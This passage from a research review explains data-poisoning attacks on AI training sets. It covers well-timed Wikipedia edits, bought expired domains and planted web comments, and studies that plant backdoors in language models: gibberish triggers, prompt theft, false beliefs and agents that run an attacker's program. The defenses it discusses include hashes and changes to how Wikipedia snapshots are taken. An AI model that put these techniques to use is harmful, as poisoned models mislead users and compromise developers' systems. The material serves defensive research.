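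The researchers don't expect anyone to poison 6.5% of Wikipedia in practice, because the site limits how quickly people can edit and blocks the IP addresses of vandals. They also chose the best value of $a$ after seeing the results, although an attacker could probably estimate it from older snapshots.

An attacker may need to poison far less than 6.5% of articles, though. Earlier attacks on image models often needed to alter only 0.01% of the data. If 6.5% of edits succeeded, an attacker could poison that share of articles by editing about one in 650. The attacker could also repeat an edit after someone removed it, which the estimate doesn't include.

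A single edit could harm an individual. DBpedia, a large database of facts, takes its information from Wikipedia snapshots. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a user who asks it which politicians were gang members. A well-timed edit could add an innocent person to the answer, and the error could remain for months because such databases update infrequently.

### Smaller languages and the limits of a passive study

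The researchers repeated the analysis for 35 other languages. The estimated share of articles that an attacker could poison ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Of the 35 editions, 22 were easier to poison than the English one. Their snapshots took less time and varied less from one to the next, so the save times were easier to predict. The larger editions, such as Spanish and Italian, had rates similar to the English edition's.

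The lowest rates may be a poor measure of how safe those editions were. In a small edition such as Slovenian, people edit so rarely that the researchers could only narrow each save time to a wide interval. Their formula assumes the worst case for the attacker at both ends of that interval, which produces a very low minimum. The reversion counts were also rougher for these languages, because none of the researchers actively contributed to any edition of Wikipedia, so they had to work out the usual words for a reversion from samples.

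Carlini and colleagues did not alter any Wikipedia articles or public datasets. They thought it would be unethical to plant harmful edits to see how long they lasted, so they relied on records of edits that other people had made. Those records can't show how editors would react to a burst of suspicious changes just before a snapshot, or how many edits an attacker could make before being blocked.

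The records also leave out false statements that nobody removed. A subtle error might last much longer than typical vandalism, so the 6.5% estimate might be too low for a careful attacker. Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness before the paper came out.

### Other ways into a text dataset

Common Crawl, the public archive of web pages, is vulnerable to a combination of the two attacks. An attacker can buy an expired domain that the archive has visited before and wait for its crawler to return. No editors check the pages, and links on the old site can lead the crawler to any number of new pages. Carlini and colleagues spent 84 cents searching ten years of the archive's records for suitable domains, but they didn't carry out this attack.

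One attacker's text would be a tiny part of the archive but can be a much larger part of a dataset built from it. One megabyte is about 0.00000025% of a monthly crawl. If the same megabyte passed the filters for CC-100, a multilingual dataset drawn from Common Crawl, it would make up about 0.001% of the English portion and 9.1% of the portion in Oromo, a language spoken mainly in Ethiopia.

The 2023 study didn't measure how much planted text would pass such filters. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, criticize earlier work for this omission and for concentrating on Wikipedia. They note that Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent open training set. Poisoning 6.5% of Wikipedia would therefore affect about 0.004% of its documents. But developers often give Wikipedia extra weight in training,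 as *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) points out, so its influence can be greater than its size suggests.

Graf and colleagues studied a different route, the comment sections of ordinary websites. They found comments on 3.4% of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl. On their own copies of these pages, they replaced the comments with short planted texts and then applied the same steps that developers use to prepare training data. The software that extracts a page's main text kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and the filters for language and quality kept 5.5% of those. The chance that a planted comment on a random page would reach the final dataset was therefore

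$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

or 0.13%. To get 250 poisoned documents into the dataset, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages. Only about 6,300 of those would have comments, so the attacker would have far fewer comments to post than pages to visit. The real number could be higher, because the 3.4% includes sites that don't let strangers post without an account.

Graf and colleagues also considered online advertisements, which let outsiders place content on other people's pages. The approach failed because the text that crawlers collected didn't include the main content of the ads.

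## How much planted text it takes to change a language model

Text planted on the web changes a chatbot only if enough of it gets through the developer's filters and its effect survives alignment training. The researchers who simulated an attack on CLIP tested their model straight after training, so they did not measure whether the effect would survive further training. In most earlier poisoning experiments on large language models, researchers planted bad examples in the alignment data rather than the pretraining data, because training a model from scratch is expensive. Alignment data is harder for an outsider to reach, since companies often select and check it by hand.

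### Poisoning 0.1% of the pretraining text

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, a team including Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr of ETH Zurich tested whether poisoned pretraining text could still affect a finished chatbot. They trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each. They poisoned 0.1% of those tokens, or 100 million, and then aligned the models on clean data.

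The researchers tried four attacks, each on its own set of models. Three were backdoors, hidden behaviors that appear only when the prompt contains a trigger string chosen by the attacker.

| Attack | Planted behavior | Needs a trigger | Result after alignment training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | Reply with gibberish | yes | Survived, for up to 100% of prompts |
| Prompt theft | Repeat the prompt, including any private instructions | yes | Survived, more strongly in larger models |
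| Jailbreaking | Comply with harmful requests | yes | No measurable rise in unsafe replies |
| Belief manipulation | Favor one product or assert a false fact | no | Survived |

The poisoned documents looked like chats between a user and an assistant. An outside attacker wouldn't know which chat format a developer would use, so the researchers wrote the documents in the formats of five other models. The planted behaviors still appeared in chats that used the developer's format.

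Models poisoned to produce gibberish wrote as coherently as clean ones when the trigger was absent, so ordinary testing would probably miss the backdoor. The researchers compared the prompt-theft backdoor with a known handwritten request that gets models to reveal their prompts. The backdoor leaked slightly less than this request on the smallest model and more on models above one billion parameters.

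Belief manipulation could affect anyone who asks about the topic. The researchers planted preferences in 50 product comparisons and 50 factual ones, such as whether Texas is larger than California. The poisoned models favored the attacker's answer more often than clean models did. But the test only compared the probabilities of two prepared answers, so it doesn't show how often a chatbot would give the false one on its own.

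Jailbreaking probably failed because safety training directly teaches a model to refuse harmful requests but doesn't teach it how to respond to a gibberish trigger. The jailbreaking trigger still often made replies incoherent. The researchers suggest that their models, trained on only about 5% of the full dataset, may have been too weak to learn the pattern.

Only the gibberish attack was tested at lower poisoning rates. It worked about as well at 0.01% as at 0.1%. After alignment, it still clearly worked at 0.001%, or one million tokens, but not at 0.0001%, the lowest rate tested.

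The researchers argue that an attacker could reach 0.1% through Wikipedia, which makes up 4.3% of the training data for OLMo, the open model whose design they used. An attacker who poisoned 6.5% of Wikipedia would control almost 0.3% of OLMo's training data. In Dolma 3, the equivalent share is about 0.004% of documents, which is far below the rate in most of these experiments but above the rate that was enough to produce gibberish.

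### A fixed number of documents

Because every model in that study trained on the same amount of text, 0.1% always meant 100 million tokens. The results therefore couldn't show whether the poison's share of the data mattered or only its amount. Developers usually train larger models on more text, so if the share matters, an attacker has to plant more text to poison a larger model.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, varied the two separately. The team came from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute, Oxford and ETH Zurich. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio for getting the best model from a given amount of computing. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through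 the data. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text. They ran each combination three times, training 72 models in total.

The planted behavior was again producing gibberish after a trigger. The researchers measured it by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. They counted the attack as successful if adding the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase was above 200 at every model size, but the attack failed with 100.

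The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. For the smallest and largest models, trained on the standard 12 billion and 260 billion tokens, the poisoned share was

$$\frac{420{,}000}{12{,}000{,}000{,}000} = 0.0035\% \qquad \frac{420{,}000}{260{,}000{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.00016\%$$

The largest model therefore learned the backdoor from a share about 22 times smaller.

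One possible explanation is that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could cancel out the effect of the extra clean text. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the attack also worked about equally well on models of the same size that had seen different amounts of clean text. Another reason may be that clean text almost never contains the trigger, so it doesn't teach the model any other response to it. If so, the finding may not apply to false beliefs, because the web has plenty of correct statements about the size of Texas, for example, and a larger dataset would contain more of them.

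The earlier results for gibberish are reasonably consistent with the attack needing a fixed amount of text. In the earlier study, 100,000 poisoned tokens were too few and one million were enough. Souly and colleagues failed with 168,000 tokens and succeeded with 420,000.

The researchers also found the same pattern with another behavior, switching from English to German after a trigger. When they resumed training Pythia 6.9B partway through, success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on, across poisoned shares from 0.1% to 5%. They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough to make it switch languages more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000.

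The threat to large models looks much more serious if poisoning takes a fixed number of documents rather than a percentage of the training data. If an attacker needed 0.1% of the data, poisoning the 13-billion-parameter model would take 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of this length. A model trained on a trillion tokens would take nearly 600,000 documents. Anthropic argues that experiments based on percentages therefore assume amounts of poisoned text that would probably never exist. If 250 documents are enough at any scale, a larger dataset helps the attacker, because it draws on more pages where the attacker could plant them.

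### Larger models and more harmful behavior

No model in the experiment had more than 13 billion parameters, so the count could still change for the much larger models that companies deploy. Anthropic also limits the finding to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors", such as producing gibberish, which a model can learn without learning to do anything useful for an attacker.

Souly and colleagues also measured the gibberish backdoor before any alignment training. In a smaller test, they tried to remove the language-switching backdoor by fine-tuning models to answer German questions in English. A hundred examples reduced the backdoor's success rate to below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and similar training reduced it almost to zero in Pythia. But these examples targeted the planted behavior directly, so a developer who didn't know what an attacker had planted couldn't write them,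 except for behaviors that safety training already covers.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous behavior, in which a model downloads and runs an attacker's program when a trigger appears. Their coauthors included Rando, Nicholas Carlini and Matthew Jagielski, all by then at Anthropic. The team trained three models on 100 billion tokens each and turned them into agents that operate a computer by typing commands. The models learned the behavior from text planted only in the pretraining data, and all later training was clean.

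The table shows the share of prompts for which an agent issued the harmful command at least once in 32 attempts, after the team poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data. An ordinary trigger is text that a user's request might naturally contain. A rare trigger is an unusual string that the attacker has to place where the agent will read it.

| Model size | Ordinary trigger | Rare trigger |
|---|---|---|
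| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Allowing 32 attempts makes these rates higher than a single attempt would, but an agent in regular use might encounter a trigger many times. Without a trigger, the poisoned models issued the command in at most 0.06% of outputs. They also did about as well as clean models on tests of ability, so those tests wouldn't reveal the backdoor.

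This attack seems to need much more text than the gibberish attack. At 0.1%, the planted text came to 100 million tokens in about 500,000 documents. When the team reduced this to 2,500 documents, or 500,000 tokens, the largest model issued the command for only 1.4% of prompts, whereas 420,000 tokens reliably produced gibberish. The comparison is rough because the 1.4% figure comes from a single run with the weaker, rare trigger, and Hu and colleagues measured it after alignment.

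Their results also suggest that larger models are more vulnerable, but they don't show whether the required number of documents stays constant. All three models trained on the same amount of text, and the largest was less than a third the size of the largest model in the gibberish experiments.

### Getting enough text through the filters

Graf and colleagues took their target of 250 poisoned documents from the study by Souly and colleagues. They estimated a success rate of 0.13% for planted comments. Allowing for a lower rate, they conclude that an attacker would have to try between 100,000 and one million pages, which they consider feasible with automated posting.

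Filtering accounts for much of the loss. Of the pages whose planted comments survived text extraction, 28.8% passed rules on features such as length and repetition. Of those, 40.4% passed the language filter, and 47.1% of the pages that passed it also passed the quality filter. The filters evaluate whole pages, so whether a planted comment survives depends largely on the text around it. When Graf and colleagues had GPT-4.1 repeatedly rewrite comments to get past the filters, the survival rate did not rise significantly.

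The estimate assumes that companies crawl the web much as Common Crawl does and filter it much as the makers of Dolma 3 did. It also ignores protections against automated posting that aren't visible in a saved page. In a larger scan of pages with comments, only about 23% let people post without an account. Counting only those pages would raise the number an attacker has to try from about 190,000 to about 820,000.

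Applying the 250-document figure to comments is even more questionable. The documents behind that figure averaged 1,680 tokens, while the planted comments averaged 37.5 words, or about 50 tokens. If the total amount of text matters, an attacker would need to get about 8,400 comments into the training set, which would mean trying more than six million pages. If the number of separate documents matters, 250 comments might be enough. Neither study tested which of the two matters.

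The type of poison also affects how likely it is to survive. Some developers use a language model to rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. When Graf and colleagues did this with GPT-4o-mini, only 1.2% of the documents containing a gibberish backdoor kept it. False or biased claims survived in 65.3% of documents, because a good paraphrase preserves meaning.

The researchers therefore tested whether planted claims would change a model. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text that favored one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus. They then measured how often each model gave a higher probability to a sentence favoring the attacker's chosen company than to the same sentence with the names swapped. The table shows the increase over a clean model, in percentage points.

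| Model size | 0.001% poisoned, before fine-tuning | 0.1% poisoned, before fine-tuning | 0.001% poisoned, after | 0.1% poisoned, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million parameters | 3.0 | 18.6 | 1.8 | 7.4 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 19.6 | 4.2 | 4.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 19.0 | 2.3 | 2.6 |

The claims clearly affected the models before fine-tuning, but most of the effect disappeared afterwards, especially in the larger models. The remaining effect of two or three points could be noise, since the researchers used only 20 test comparisons for each pair of companies.

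Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend, in which larger models retained more of the planted behavior. The variety of the poisoned text may explain part of the difference. Graf and colleagues repeated 40 short passages for each pair of companies, while Hu and colleagues generated their documents from thousands of topics in dozens of styles. The two teams also planted very different behaviors, so larger models may be less susceptible to some kinds of poisoning than to others.

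### Telling poisoned training from retrieved text

These researchers trained their own models or, for some tests, altered existing ones. None of them poisoned the pretraining data of a model in public use, and Graf and colleagues only simulated planting comments. The experiments show what an attacker might achieve, but they aren't evidence that anyone has poisoned a deployed model this way.

A false answer from a chatbot is also weak evidence of poisoned pretraining, because many chatbots search the web while answering. If someone posts a false claim today and a chatbot repeats it tomorrow, the chatbot probably retrieved the page in a search. In that case, the model's parameters haven't changed, and the error may disappear when the page does. Poisoned pretraining can affect answers without any search, and the effect lasts until further training removes it.

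One way to tell them apart is to turn off web search and ask again. If the claim still appears in the answer, the model probably learned it in training. But this wouldn't prove that someone had planted the claim, since models also learn ordinary mistakes from the web. To show poisoning, an investigator would need other evidence, such as many coordinated pages in the training data.

The two methods can also work together. A website owner who had planted a gibberish backdoor could put the trigger on their own pages, so that any chatbot that retrieved those pages would produce nonsense. The 2024 pretraining team suggested this as a way for publishers to protect copyrighted text.

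Backdoors are even harder to investigate than false claims, because a tester who doesn't know the trigger sees a normal model. Searching the training data may not help either, because carefully constructed text can plant a behavior that never appears in the data, as Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues showed in *Winter Soldier*. They also proposed that dataset owners plant such behaviors to detect whether someone has trained a model on their data.

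Developers are best placed to find out how vulnerable production models are. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* proposes that they add harmless backdoors to their own large training runs at several poisoning rates, then check which ones survive. Because developers would know every trigger, they could directly measure persistence in models far larger than any in these experiments.

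## What dataset maintainers and Wikimedia changed, and why

Carlini and colleagues proposed a defense for each of their two poisoning attacks. They asked dataset maintainers to publish a fingerprint of every image to stop attackers from swapping images, and suggested that Wikimedia change how it takes its snapshots to stop well-timed Wikipedia edits. Maintainers of six of the ten datasets in the study added the fingerprints, but the most popular download tool still doesn't check them by default. Wikimedia acknowledged the weakness, but the researchers don't report any change to its snapshots.

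### How a hash exposes a swapped image

The simplest fix would be to distribute the images themselves instead of a list of links. *YFCC100M*, a large collection of photos and videos, does this. *ScatSpotter* (2024), a small dataset for training detectors of dog waste, can also be downloaded under identifiers computed from its contents, so nobody can change the data without changing the identifier. For the largest datasets, storage costs, privacy and copyright make distributing the images unrealistic.

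Cryptographic hashes let the images stay on their original websites. SHA-256, the function Carlini and colleagues recommend, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number. Changing one pixel produces a completely different number, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same one. The defense has four steps:

1. The maintainer collects an image $x_i$ and computes its hash, $h_i = H(x_i)$.
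2. The maintainer publishes the hash next to the image's URL and caption.
3. Later, a developer's download tool fetches whatever the URL now serves, $x_i'$, and computes $H(x_i')$.
4. If the two hashes differ, the tool discards the image.

If an attacker has bought the old gardening site and put a different picture at the tulip photograph's URL, the hashes won't match and the tool will drop the picture. The attacker can still remove the tulip photograph from the dataset but can't replace it.

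A hash protects users only if the maintainer computes it before an attacker takes over the address. That may not have happened with LAION-400M, because nobody saved its original image files. Unless LAION recorded hashes when it built the dataset, the ones it added after the researchers' warning must come from a later download. If an attacker had already swapped an image by then, its hash would match the attacker's version. The researchers looked for past attacks and found no malicious swaps, so this probably didn't happen on a large scale.

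Users also have to trust the maintainer's list. Someone who broke into the maintainer's server could replace both a URL and its hash, or send different lists to different people. For the longer term, Carlini and colleagues suggest a public log of every published list, similar to the logs that browsers use to catch fraudulent website certificates. Users could then check that they had all received the same list.

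### Which datasets publish hashes

The table shows which datasets publish cryptographic hashes of their images.

| Dataset | Cryptographic hashes of the images |
|---|---|
| CC-3M and Conceptual 12M | Added after the warning |
| LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B | Added after the warning |
| PubFig and FaceScrub | Published before the study |
| COYO-700M | No, only perceptual hashes |
| VGG Face | No |
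| MMC4-FF, Falcon RefinedWeb and OBELISC (all 2023) | No |
| CommonPool (2023) | Published with the dataset |

The paper's list of datasets still marks the six that added hashes as having none, probably because it describes them as they were before the warning. LAION-5B already had hashes then, but they covered only the text of each URL and caption, so they couldn't show whether an image had changed.

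Google researchers made two of the six datasets, CC-3M and Conceptual 12M, and LAION made the other four. Romain Beaumont, who wrote the download tool img2dataset, also co-wrote both papers on the LAION datasets, and Carlini and colleagues thank him for discussions about datasets and defenses. They therefore had to persuade only a small group of people.

Beaumont also co-wrote *DataComp* (2023) with many others. It came out two months after the poisoning paper and introduced CommonPool, a list of 12.8 billion captioned images taken from Common Crawl, with a SHA-256 hash for each image. *DataComp* cites Carlini and colleagues and gives poisoning as the reason for the hashes. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), an audit of CommonPool, also lists image hashes among the published data.

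CommonPool's hashes record the images its makers downloaded, so they protect only against swaps made after that download. Those images may already have differed from what was online when Common Crawl collected the links. The links came from crawls between 2014 and 2022, so some domains had years to change hands before the makers downloaded the images.

CommonPool's makers also published the vector that a CLIP model computed from each image. A developer can recompute the vector from the downloaded picture and compare the two, which is how Carlini and colleagues found changed images in LAION-400M. The published data also includes a score for how well each image matches its caption, which DataComp's filtering tools use to choose which images to keep. If an attacker replaces an image, the published score stays the same, so a developer who relied on that score alone would keep the poisoned image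 even if a new score would have exposed it.

LAION has also made a major revision to LAION-5B since the poisoning study, but for a different reason. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the dataset linked to suspected child sexual abuse material. LAION (2024) announced a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, on August 30, 2024. It had found the illegal material using lists of links and image hashes from outside organizations. LAION used these hashes to recognize known illegal images, whereas the defense against poisoning uses hashes to confirm that an image hasn't changed.

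It is unclear whether Re-LAION-5B kept the SHA-256 hashes of its images. In May 2026, the download page for one version of LAION's English-language list had no description of the dataset, though it showed 1,781 downloads in the previous month.

### Which tools check them

Hashes help only if someone compares them with the downloaded images. PubFig and FaceScrub published hashes but no official download tool, so users relied on third-party scripts. Carlini and colleagues examined the six most popular scripts for each dataset and found that only one per dataset could verify hashes. The FaceScrub script did so by default, while PubFig users had to run a separate program.

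Most people download larger datasets with img2dataset. Carlini and colleagues added an option to the tool to check SHA-256 hashes during downloads. As of October 2026, the tool's documentation shows this option off by default. The tool computes and stores each image's hash, but doesn't compare it with the published one unless the user names the column that contains the published hashes.

The documentation recommends the check to people who want to be "extra safe" and warns that it will reject some good images. Its example uses MD5, an older hash function. People can create two files with the same MD5 hash, but an attacker replacing someone else's photograph would have to match its existing hash, which remains impractical.

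Someone who downloads LAION-400M with the default settings has no protection against swapped images. They can check for swaps afterwards, because img2dataset stores the hash of each original file even when it resizes the image.

DataComp provides a script that downloads CommonPool through img2dataset. Its instructions don't mention hash checking, although the script may turn it on automatically.

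### What a strict check throws away

Websites often resize images, recompress them or replace them with sharper versions, and any of these edits changes the hash. If the gardening site's original owner shrinks the tulip photograph to make the page load faster, a strict check will discard it just as it would an attacker's picture.

Carlini and colleagues measured the effect of strict hash checking on CC-3M, for which they had the original files from 2018. Of its 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Strict checking would therefore have discarded 1.8 million available images and left a third of the original dataset.

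An attacker with $1,000 could have bought domains hosting at least 0.08% of CC-3M, or about 2,600 images. To be certain of excluding those, a developer would have had to give up 1.8 million images that were still available, nearly 700 times as many. Even an attacker who bought every expired domain could have controlled at most about 34,000 images.

A newer dataset can have the same problem. More than 40% of the images in LAION-400M had changed noticeably within a year of its release. A strict check against the original files would have rejected those images and probably many others with changes too small for the researchers' comparison to detect.

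The researchers conclude that strict checking can make a dataset much less useful, but they counted the lost images and did not report how well a model trained on the rest would perform. Results from DataComp suggest that such losses may do little harm when the dataset is large. Training on random subsets of its images made little difference to the models until the subsets became small. At the largest scale, carefully selecting 1.4 billion of the 12.8 billion images raised accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, from 72.3% to 79.2%.

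Hash checking favors websites that rarely change their files, so it removes images neither at random nor according to quality. Those websites may show different things from websites that change their files often. Cutting CC-3M to 1.1 million images could also hurt more than removing the same share of a dataset with billions of images. A direct test would compare models trained on the same dataset with and without the rejected images.

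### Why perceptual hashes don't solve this

COYO-700M uses a perceptual hash, which gives similar values to images that look alike, so an image usually still matches after it is resized or compressed. A simple version divides a picture into an 8 × 8 grid and records whether each square is brighter or darker than average. A smaller copy of the tulip photograph would have nearly the same pattern.

This tolerance also helps an attacker. Many different pictures share the same pattern of light and dark squares, so the attacker can adjust the brightness of an unrelated photo until its pattern matches that of the tulips. Researchers have also found ways to fool more advanced perceptual hashes, which use more complicated features. The attacker can also read the target hash in the published list and test altered images privately until one passes.

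Perceptual hashes would catch a careless swap, such as a squatter replacing every picture with the same advertisement, but Carlini and colleagues argue that the hashes wouldn't meaningfully prevent deliberate poisoning. They leave to future work the search for a check that tolerates harmless changes but blocks malicious ones.

### Random order and delayed release for Wikipedia

Checking hashes can't stop a well-timed Wikipedia edit, because the planted text is already in the official snapshot that everyone downloads, so the hash would match. Carlini and colleagues therefore suggested two changes to the snapshot process.

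The first was to save articles in random order. An attacker could then no longer predict when the program would reach a particular article and would have to keep a false edit in place for the whole snapshot. The researchers put the average time to detect vandalism on English Wikipedia at $\Delta = 2.5$ hours. If the snapshot runs from $t_0$ to $t_n$ and takes 24 hours, the share of articles protected from an edit made at a random time is

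$$1 - \frac{\Delta}{t_n - t_0} = 1 - \frac{2.5}{24} \approx 0.896$$

The paper gives this as 89.5%. It assumes that the attacker doesn't use new accounts to restore edits after someone removes them.

By this estimate, about 10.4% of edits would remain in the snapshot under random order, more than the 6.5% the researchers estimated for well-timed edits under the predictable order. The comparison doesn't show how much random order would improve on the existing system, because the 6.5% is a deliberate minimum and the 10.4% comes from a simple average. Random order should still help by removing the advantage of good timing, but an attacker could succeed by luck.

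It would also help smaller editions less unless Wikimedia slowed their snapshots. If a snapshot took three hours and editors needed 2.5 hours to remove a false edit, the formula would give a protection rate of 17%. Removal may take much longer in languages with few active editors.

The second suggestion was to wait before releasing a snapshot. If an editor removed a false sentence soon after the program saved the article, Wikimedia could correct the saved copy before anyone downloaded it.

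Wikimedia would have to accept only corrections from trusted editors during the delay. Otherwise an attacker could use that time to delete accurate text or undo someone else's correction. Carlini and colleagues estimate from past edits that extending the correction window from five minutes to a day would raise the share of vandalism that editors catch from 50% to 90%, leaving a fifth as much in the snapshot.

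The researchers consider this the more comprehensive defense, and a one-day wait seems a small inconvenience for developers who train on snapshots that are often weeks or months old. But the defense works only if somebody notices the edit. An attacker could choose a rarely visited article or make a series of changes that each look reasonable to a human reader.

The paper doesn't report that Wikimedia adopted either defense, and it is unclear whether Wikimedia has since changed its process. Developers could partly protect themselves without its help. Wikipedia publishes its full edit history, so a developer could wait a few weeks after a snapshot and then, before training, remove any edits in it that editors had since reverted.

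### Why neither defense suits Common Crawl

Common Crawl also distributes the same copy to everyone, so hashes can confirm that a download is complete, but not that a page was trustworthy when the crawler visited it. The maintainer of an image dataset can at least treat the first download as the reference, whereas Common Crawl has no earlier trusted version to compare with a new page.

Delaying the release wouldn't help much either, because Common Crawl has no community of editors to correct the pages it saves, and someone who has bought an expired domain can leave planted text online indefinitely. A large change to a page isn't a useful warning sign, since honest website owners rewrite their pages too.

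Carlini and colleagues mention one alternative, accepting information only if it appears on many separate websites. For instance, a developer might keep an image and caption only if the same pair appeared on several sites. An attacker would then have to control more sites, but the developer would lose everything that appears in only one place, including most original writing. The method would also be hard to combine with deduplication, because developers routinely delete the repeated text it relies on.

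For language models, this gap matters more than the weakness in Wikipedia's snapshots. Graf and colleagues note that Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents in Dolma 3 and all of those in DCLM and FineWeb, two other large training sets, so even a perfect defense for Wikipedia would leave most of this text unprotected.

### How developers screen pretraining text

Developers filter web text mainly to remove pages that are badly written, repetitive or in the wrong language. The Dolma 3 filters that Graf and colleagues tested kept 5.5% of pages with planted comments and 7.2% of the same kind of pages with their original comments. The difference was not significant, so the filters were not removing pages because of the planted comments.

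A deduplication step had no effect on the planted comments either. It compared whole pages, so two different news articles with the same comment would not count as duplicates. A filter that looked for repeated passages might do better, but it would also remove legitimate quotations, and an attacker could vary the wording.

CommonPool's makers used hashes specifically to protect against poisoning. They also screened their images for sexual content, removed obscene captions and blurred faces. These other steps were not checks for poisoning, though the sexual-content filter might remove some poisoned images by accident.

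How companies screen the data for their commercial models is much less clear. Anthropic researchers co-wrote the studies on planting gibberish and harmful commands in pretraining data, but those studies describe experiments, not Anthropic's own data checks. CommonPool is the clearest case of a project adopting a safeguard because of the 2023 paper. Graf and colleagues also cite the paper, but as earlier research on how poisoned data gets into a dataset.

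### Why uptake was partial

The best-supported explanation for why hash checking remains optional is the loss of images. Publishing hashes takes little effort, but developers who check them can lose much of the dataset. According to Carlini and colleagues, LAION-400M's maintainers made hashes optional "because many people prefer a high accuracy model to a secure one". This is the researchers' account, but it fits img2dataset's default setting and its warning about losing good images.

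The number of people involved explains more about whether hashes are checked than about whether they are published. Two organizations could add hashes to six datasets, but every developer who downloads one has to decide whether to verify it. By contrast, OpenAI could change its API for all its customers at once. The closest equivalent here would be to turn on checking by default in img2dataset. This would affect most downloads, but users would unexpectedly get much smaller datasets, and it would do nothing for datasets without hashes.

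Limited resources may have mattered for VGG Face, which dates from 2015 and may no longer have an active maintainer, but they are a weaker explanation for LAION. LAION (2023) describes itself as a nonprofit, yet after the Stanford report it found the resources to revise a dataset with more than 5.85 billion entries. 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being Cleaned of Child Sexual Abuse Material* reports that LAION removed 2,236 links. That is about 0.00004% of the entries.

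In that case, outsiders had found suspected illegal material in the dataset, and removing it meant losing almost no data. The poisoning study had shown that an attack was possible, but nobody had found one, and strict checking would have removed far more images. Both differences made it easier for LAION to leave the decision to users. The lack of a known attack may also have made the problem seem less urgent to Wikimedia, especially since poisoned snapshots would mainly harm the developers who trained on them.

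When reviewers objected that ordinary integrity checks would stop the attack, Carlini and colleagues compared it to SQL injection, in which an attacker slips database commands into a website's input form. SQL injection remains a threat because many programmers don't use the long-known defense against it. Developers have a better excuse for skipping hash checks, though, because the checks would discard two-thirds of CC-3M, while preventing SQL injection involves no comparable loss.
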